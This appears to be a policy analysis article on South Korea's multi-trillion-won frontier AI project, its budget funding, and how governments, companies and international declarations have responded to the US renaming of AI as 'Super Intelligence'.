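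Park also asked whether raising 11 trillion won would put pressure on businesses. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* records the question but no direct reply from Bae. It's a fair question, because Korean governments have a history of pressing large companies for contributions. On Facebook, Park also voiced a suspicion that the new company would provide well-paid jobs for political allies. There is no evidence for that yet, which is unsurprising because the company doesn't exist.

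Companies in the contest also have a complaint, because they entered on the understanding that the final two would get another year of support on the original terms. Ryu has promised that the ministry will still choose two, but is considering whether to support them differently. The vice minister also pointed out that the application guidelines allowed the government to change or suspend its support if the budget required it. That may be legally sound, but it won't do much to reassure companies that spent a year on the contest.

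### Spending trillions to catch a model Korea can't use

Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party asked whether the ministry meant to spend more than 4 trillion won to reach the level of Mythos when it hadn't even obtained access. Bae admitted that Korea had no access but said it had to try to reach the current frontier anyway.

Korea's lack of access to Mythos is an argument both for and against building its own model. Engineers who can't test Mythos will find it harder to know what they have to match, and the government could perhaps negotiate access for much less than 4 trillion won. But if Washington controls who may use the best hacking tool in the world, Korean banks and hospitals can't count on having it when they need it for defence.

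The timetable weakens the defensive case. The ministry hopes to choose a developer in February 2027, and training a very large model takes months after the chips arrive. Mythos will be at least a year old by then. Korea would be defending itself against the AI of 2027 or 2028 with a model that, if it met Ryu's target, would be close to China's open models. Bae promised Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party a model good enough to "respond to" Mythos, which is easier than equalling it. A weaker model could still find many flaws in Korean software before attackers do, and the ministry's budget separately funds AI specialised in security. According to Lee Kyung-tae, Bae argued at the same hearing that specialised models weren't enough and that frontier models enabled defence as well as attack.

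Bae also told the committee that Korea was the only country that could develop frontier AI after the United States and China. Stanford University's count of notable AI models for 2025 gives some support for ranking Korea third, with 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and 8 from Korea, up from one Korean model the year before. But the count doesn't show that Korea can build a frontier model, let alone that no other country could.

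Lee Jun-seok of the small conservative Reform Party made a broader criticism two days after the first hearing, when another committee questioned the budget ministry. He argued that the American approach relies on companies with enormous computing resources and the Chinese one on building everything at home and selling it cheaply, and asked what the Korean approach was. He said the projects' names kept changing and the goals kept growing, but each time the government planned to buy more Nvidia chips. Lee asked why Korea always had to buy chips when OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies, and whether the country had become a "Jensen Huang republic", as Kim Hyun-gu (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이준석 "4.7조 프론티어 AI, 한국 전략 안 보여…'젠슨황 공화국' 됐나"*, reported.

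Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, answered that Korea should own its basic equipment because supply could become uncertain, and that it couldn't give up on having its own AI. He was applying Bae's argument about dependence to hardware. The weakness in this argument is that the chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and are subject to American export policy. Owning them is safer than renting, but Korea would depend on Nvidia again when the next generation of chips came out.

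### "We cannot afford to slow down"

Bae treats superintelligence as a reason to hurry, though in the debate over restricting AI it is usually a reason to stop. In September, before the renaming, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies were calling for slower development for public safety. Bae responded on social media that a leading country adjusting its pace was "an entirely different matter" from a country doing so while it was still catching up and had to create new markets. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* quotes his conclusion: "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development."

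Bae was concerned that countries without frontier models would fall behind in industry and national security as well as in technology. He added that work on safety and trust had to keep up with development. Trump, by contrast, dismissed worries about AI safety as "a hoax" that same week. Bae's position is also consistent with his support for a kill switch at the October audit.

The argument is strongest while Korea stays behind. A country that reproduces what others built a year earlier adds little to the danger from unprecedented systems, and if it stopped, the countries ahead of it would continue. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a hacking ability is still dangerous even if someone else had it first. Each new developer of a Mythos-level model is another organisation that could lose control of it or have it stolen.

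A second difficulty is that any country except the leader can make Bae's argument, and the leader can reply that it can't slow down either while so many others are trying to catch up. Bae's post doesn't resolve this, and I'm not sure a single middle-sized country could. Korea could commit to slowing down if the others did, and it would give up nothing until they agreed, but Bae didn't offer that in the reported remarks.

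### The December budget vote

The National Assembly passed a record 825 trillion won budget for 2027 on 2 December. The vote was 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to UA.News' *South Korea approves record budget for 2027*.

The new Future Fund, which collects extra tax revenue from Korea's booming semiconductor industry, pays for the frontier project. The People Power Party had wanted to use that revenue to repay government debt. Under a compromise, the fund went ahead, but the government can change spending amounts by only up to 20% without parliament's approval, instead of the 30% it had requested, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

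The next day, the ministry confirmed its own share of 29.729 trillion won, slightly more than it had asked for. It set aside 4.6 trillion won for chips, data infrastructure and talent. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* criticizes the published material for being only about two pages long and doesn't mention the frontier project by name.

Those are the same three items that came to 4.675 trillion won in the September proposal, so the project's funding appears almost unchanged. The old total would normally round to 4.7 trillion, so the new figure could reflect a cut of between 25 billion and 125 billion won, or it could be the old total with the last digits dropped. Seo had already reported the cost as 4.6 trillion won in covering the 6 October hearing, two months before the vote.

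A much larger cut seems unlikely. Head Topics' *2027년 예산안 825조 원 규모로 시한 내 가결, 역대 최대 증액*, which condenses a news agency report, reports that the fund's project spending fell by 6 trillion won, from 45.4 trillion to 39.4 trillion. If legislators had spread that cut evenly, the frontier project would have lost about 620 billion won, and the ministry's figure would be nearer 4.1 trillion.

Funding for later years is less secure. The National Assembly's budget office expects no extra tax revenue to flow into the fund from 2029, according to Segye Ilbo's *[단독] 162조원 미래기금 심사 근거 요구에... "적합" 한 줄짜리 답변 내놓은 기획처*. When the office asked the budget ministry why it considered the fund sound, the ministry replied in one sentence that the fund was suitable. The chips are a single purchase, but electricity and staff are continuing costs, and a company at the frontier would need new chips within a few years.

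The project had money by early December but no settled structure. The government has decided to invest by buying shares, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances. When Bae last described the plans in detail, on 23 October, the ministry was still considering whether to set up a special purpose company for the project. It hadn't decided the size of the state's stake, the model's performance target or how much of an advantage to give the foundation model finalists. Earlier that month, Ryu said the ministry hadn't seriously examined whether to allow foreign investors.

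Applicants will probably have to commit before they know who those finalists are. The ministry planned to open applications as soon as the budget passed, about two months before the judges choose the final two. An AI industry insider who had judged the contest told Lee Na-yeon that the companies were bound to find this confusing. No call for applications had appeared by 5 December, three days after the vote.

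## Do other governments use the term, and could Korea be pressed to?

At the United Nations in September, Trump presented the new name as a test of his influence. "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do, and maybe I don't," he told the General Assembly, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tells U.N. He’s Renaming AI Based on a Social Media Poll*. By early December, no other government had announced that it would call the technology Super Intelligence, and none had publicly refused. But in November, nine countries, including South Korea, had joined the United States in signing a declaration that uses the term.

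In his "enemy" post of 8 October, Trump called the new name widely accepted, according to UDN's Chinese translation. At that point, China's was the only foreign government that the White House could claim had agreed to the name, and Beijing had given a different account.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, a few days before Trump signed the order. Late on the last evening, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The Korean news site iNews24 published a translation of that sentence about two hours later.

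China published its own list of eight outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which can be compared with the Chinese list:

| | White House fact sheet | China's list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
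| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Emergency channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement to use the new name | Yes | Not mentioned |

Both governments described the same talks and channel, but only one reported an agreement about the name. The Chinese list included minor matters too, and its last item is the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American fact sheet, which also mentions the pandas.

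On 26 September China's foreign ministry answered a question about the difference. The spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, that the technology was still developing, and that all sides could talk further and "seek consensus". The full Chinese answer is three sentences long and uses 人工智能, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, three times. It never uses the new name. The call to seek consensus suggests that Xi had not already agreed to the name.

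Mint's *US-China AI hotline* notes, however, that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of the conversation. Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), which carries the state news agency Xinhua's English version of Beijing's answer, emphasizes respect in its headline.

That description is also weaker than the fact sheet's. In the post that Mint quotes, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Perhaps Trump praised the name, Xi responded politely, and White House staff wrote this up as an agreement. That would fit all three accounts, but nobody outside the room can confirm it.

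Chinese usage hasn't changed since. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming Trump-Xi meeting would advance the dialogue on SI, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). When the two leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for cooperation against the safety risks of "artificial intelligence (AI)", according to the official account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

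China hadn't confirmed the agreement. On 6 October, the day the Korean official spoke to The Korea Times, Cho Hee-sun (조희선, 2026) pointed out in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun that China's announcement didn't mention it. So Korea's science ministry wasn't holding out alone against a name that both AI superpowers had adopted.

### A joke from Canada, and a lot of silence

Reporters asked Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, about the new name, "super intelligence", on 22 September, the day of Trump's UN speech. Solomon replied that Canadians are "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things" and that they care about the substance.

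The joke referred to Trump's attempt a month earlier, after Canada pulled out of trade talks, to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America". Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, a Canadian Press story, treats Solomon's answer as declining to comment. That seems right, because although he was obviously unenthusiastic, he didn't say what Canada would write in its own documents, and the US order was still a week away.

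Japan, Britain, India and the European Union have no known public position on the name. That doesn't mean much, because a government that is content with "AI" has no reason to announce it, and the Korean ministry's view is public only because a newspaper asked.

In Japan, advice on usage has come from the press instead. The technology site ASCII.jp advised readers to treat SI as the Trump administration's own label and warned against translating it as 超知能, the Japanese word for superintelligence. The site's advice isn't government policy, but it shows that Japan has the same translation problem as Korea.

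### Companies that changed, and companies that signed

Elon Musk has gone furthest, writing on X on 4 October that there was no more AI, only SI. When a user asked whether his AI company, SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, he said it would. Cho reported that Musk gave no date, and that the company's website and official account still used the name SpaceXAI at the time. The company had changed its name from xAI to SpaceXAI only in July.

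Segye Ilbo reported that Mark Zuckerberg had switched to "SI" on earnings calls. This was a smaller change, because Meta already used "superintelligence" as a brand. According to the October column in OhmyNews, Jensen Huang of Nvidia once said "artificial intelligence" and corrected himself, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still use "AI".

Executives of those three companies had nevertheless signed the voluntary safety accord of 29 September, which has Trump's new name in its title. The column calls it the White House accord on Super Intelligence. Prothom Alo, a newspaper in Bangladesh, names Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the signatories. The companies kept their own wording everywhere outside the accord.

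The clearest commercial effect was in Slovenia, whose web addresses end in .si. Citing the BBC, Prothom Alo reports that people registered about 44,000 such addresses in September, compared with fewer than 2,000 in August. They registered 11,000 of these on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. This is poor evidence that people have adopted the term, because addresses are cheap to register and many of the buyers were probably hoping to resell them.

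### The declaration Korea signed in San Francisco

South Korea has signed at least one document that uses the new name. On Sunday 15 November, Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The declaration calls on the signatories to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to promote "super intelligence-led growth", according to The Korea Times' *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026).

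The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a State Department programme that began in December 2025. It aims to secure the things AI depends on, such as chips, minerals, energy and shipping, among countries friendly to Washington. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* lists the ten signatories as Korea, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Newspim reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards.

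The declaration also explains the term. *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언*, from the Korean service of the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, reports that the text describes what it protects as the technology and infrastructure needed for the "SI" supply chain, and that it adds a note saying some participants use SI to mean artificial intelligence.

That sentence looks like a compromise, although nobody has published an account of the negotiations. "Some participants" certainly includes the United States and doesn't have to include anyone else, so Korea could sign without adopting SI as its own name for the technology. The wording still favors the American side, because the text uses its term. A draft written in Seoul would more naturally have said "AI", with a note that some participants call it SI.

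The explanation also seems inconsistent with the US order's rule against acknowledging the old terms. The State Department signed a declaration that uses the old term to explain the new one, presumably so that the nine other governments signing it would understand it.

None of this contradicts the science ministry, because its official had been asked about Korea's own terminology and a different ministry signed the declaration five weeks later. But the signing does show that the Taiwanese headline "South Korea refuses" was too strong, because the Korean government doesn't object to the American term enough to stay out of an agreement it wants to join.

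Korean-language coverage mostly dropped the term again. VOA's headline refers to protecting the "AI" supply chain, and the article uses 초지능(SI), *chojineung* with the American abbreviation, only where it describes the declaration's wording. Newspim uses the same Korean word and explains that SI is what Trump calls AI. The day after the signing, Kim held separate talks with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. The Korea Times' report on those talks, based on the foreign ministry's account, uses "AI" throughout.

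### Other documents that could carry the term

The OhmyNews columnist predicted in October that the American term would soon enter allies' diplomatic and defence papers, and then company contracts and procurement. The first part came true within weeks. The United States didn't need to threaten its allies, because American officials have to write "SI" in their drafts, and a country that wants the agreement has little reason to reject it over one word.

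Pax Silica will probably produce more such drafts. The State Department has proposed five working groups, on subjects such as industry's adoption of AI and supply chain security, though VOA notes that the announcement didn't specify which ones Korea would join. Korea and the United States also have investments to discuss. Kim described Korean plans for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines), which an American official following the order strictly would have to write as "physical SI".

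The term could also come up in defence talks. The two countries' defence ministers hold a Security Consultative Meeting every year, and the 2025 meeting ended with a joint statement. The next one has been delayed to early 2027, with a preparatory meeting in Washington planned for December, according to Oh Dong-ryong (오동룡, 2026), in *한미 SCM 결국 해 넘긴다*. The term could enter a joint statement as part of a name, since the Pentagon now has a Super Intelligence Office. But the main item on the agenda is who commands Korean forces in wartime, and neither side is likely to push hard on vocabulary.

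Larger meetings are harder for Washington to control. The 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which include Korea, China and the United States, argued over the wording of their joint document in Shenzhen in November. Taiwan's delegation told reporters that the disputed terms included "AI" and "SI". It warned against treating the argument as simply America against China, and said that APEC members may negotiate until the last moment in any year, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026).

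In Xinhua's Chinese account of the result, the leaders used "artificial intelligence", for example in a passage on criminals misusing the technology. The English term they agreed on may be different, because the name had already varied between languages at the September summit. The leaders also adopted a second statement, whose title in People's Daily Online's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) uses neither term. This may be accidental, since diplomats often used "emerging technologies" long before this dispute.

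Negotiators who can't agree on the name therefore have at least three ways out:

- They can use "SI" and explain it, as in San Francisco.
- They can choose a broader phrase, such as "emerging technologies".
- Each government can publish its own account in its own words, as Washington and Beijing did.

China hosted the APEC meeting, but the United States will host the next big one, the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Korea is also a G20 member. The host normally drafts the leaders' statement, so "SI" could be in the text from the start, and other members would have to argue for removing it. In October, the US Treasury sought to include the term in a statement by the International Monetary Fund's steering committee.

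A jointly signed text in English and Korean would be more awkward, since negotiators check the two versions against each other. But the Korean version could use 인공지능 (*ingong jineung*). Since the US order only relabels artificial intelligence, this would be an accurate translation of the new name, and it would avoid the confusion that *chojineung* causes. Washington might dislike the result, but it would have trouble showing that the translation was wrong.

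Korea can therefore be pressed quite easily to use the term in English, and in November it may have needed little pressure. Getting the Korean state to change its own vocabulary would be much harder, because Korea would have to rewrite laws and rename institutions for no obvious benefit. There is no public sign that Washington has asked for that.

### Tariffs and Alaskan gas

UDN and World Journal, the Taiwanese-owned newspapers that reported Korea's supposed refusal, linked it to the quarrel over tariffs and over Trump's claim, which Seoul disputed, that Korea would invest up to $54 billion in Alaskan gas. Both also cite unnamed analysts who thought Trump kept bringing up Korean investment to promote his tariff policy before the November midterm elections.

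Neither paper gives any evidence that the quarrel affected the ministry's answer. The analysts were explaining why Trump talked about Korean investment. The reporter, not the analysts, connected that to Korea's use of "AI".

The theory also has a logical problem, because a tariff dispute could push Korea either way. The government might refuse a favour out of anger or grant it out of worry, since saying "SI" in English is a very small concession and tariffs cost Korean exporters a great deal. Strained relations therefore don't explain much about the answer the ministry gave. Solomon, who was also speaking during a trade dispute with Washington, alluded to Trump's habit of renaming things, whereas the Korean official said only that the ministry hadn't considered the terminology.

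Korea's later behaviour doesn't look like a protest either. In October Korea announced investment projects in the United States, though The Korea Times' report on Kim's talks doesn't specify whether Alaskan gas was among them. On 15 November Kim signed the declaration on "super intelligence-led growth". The next day she asked Helberg for American support for the projects and for assurances that Korean businesspeople could visit the United States without trouble.
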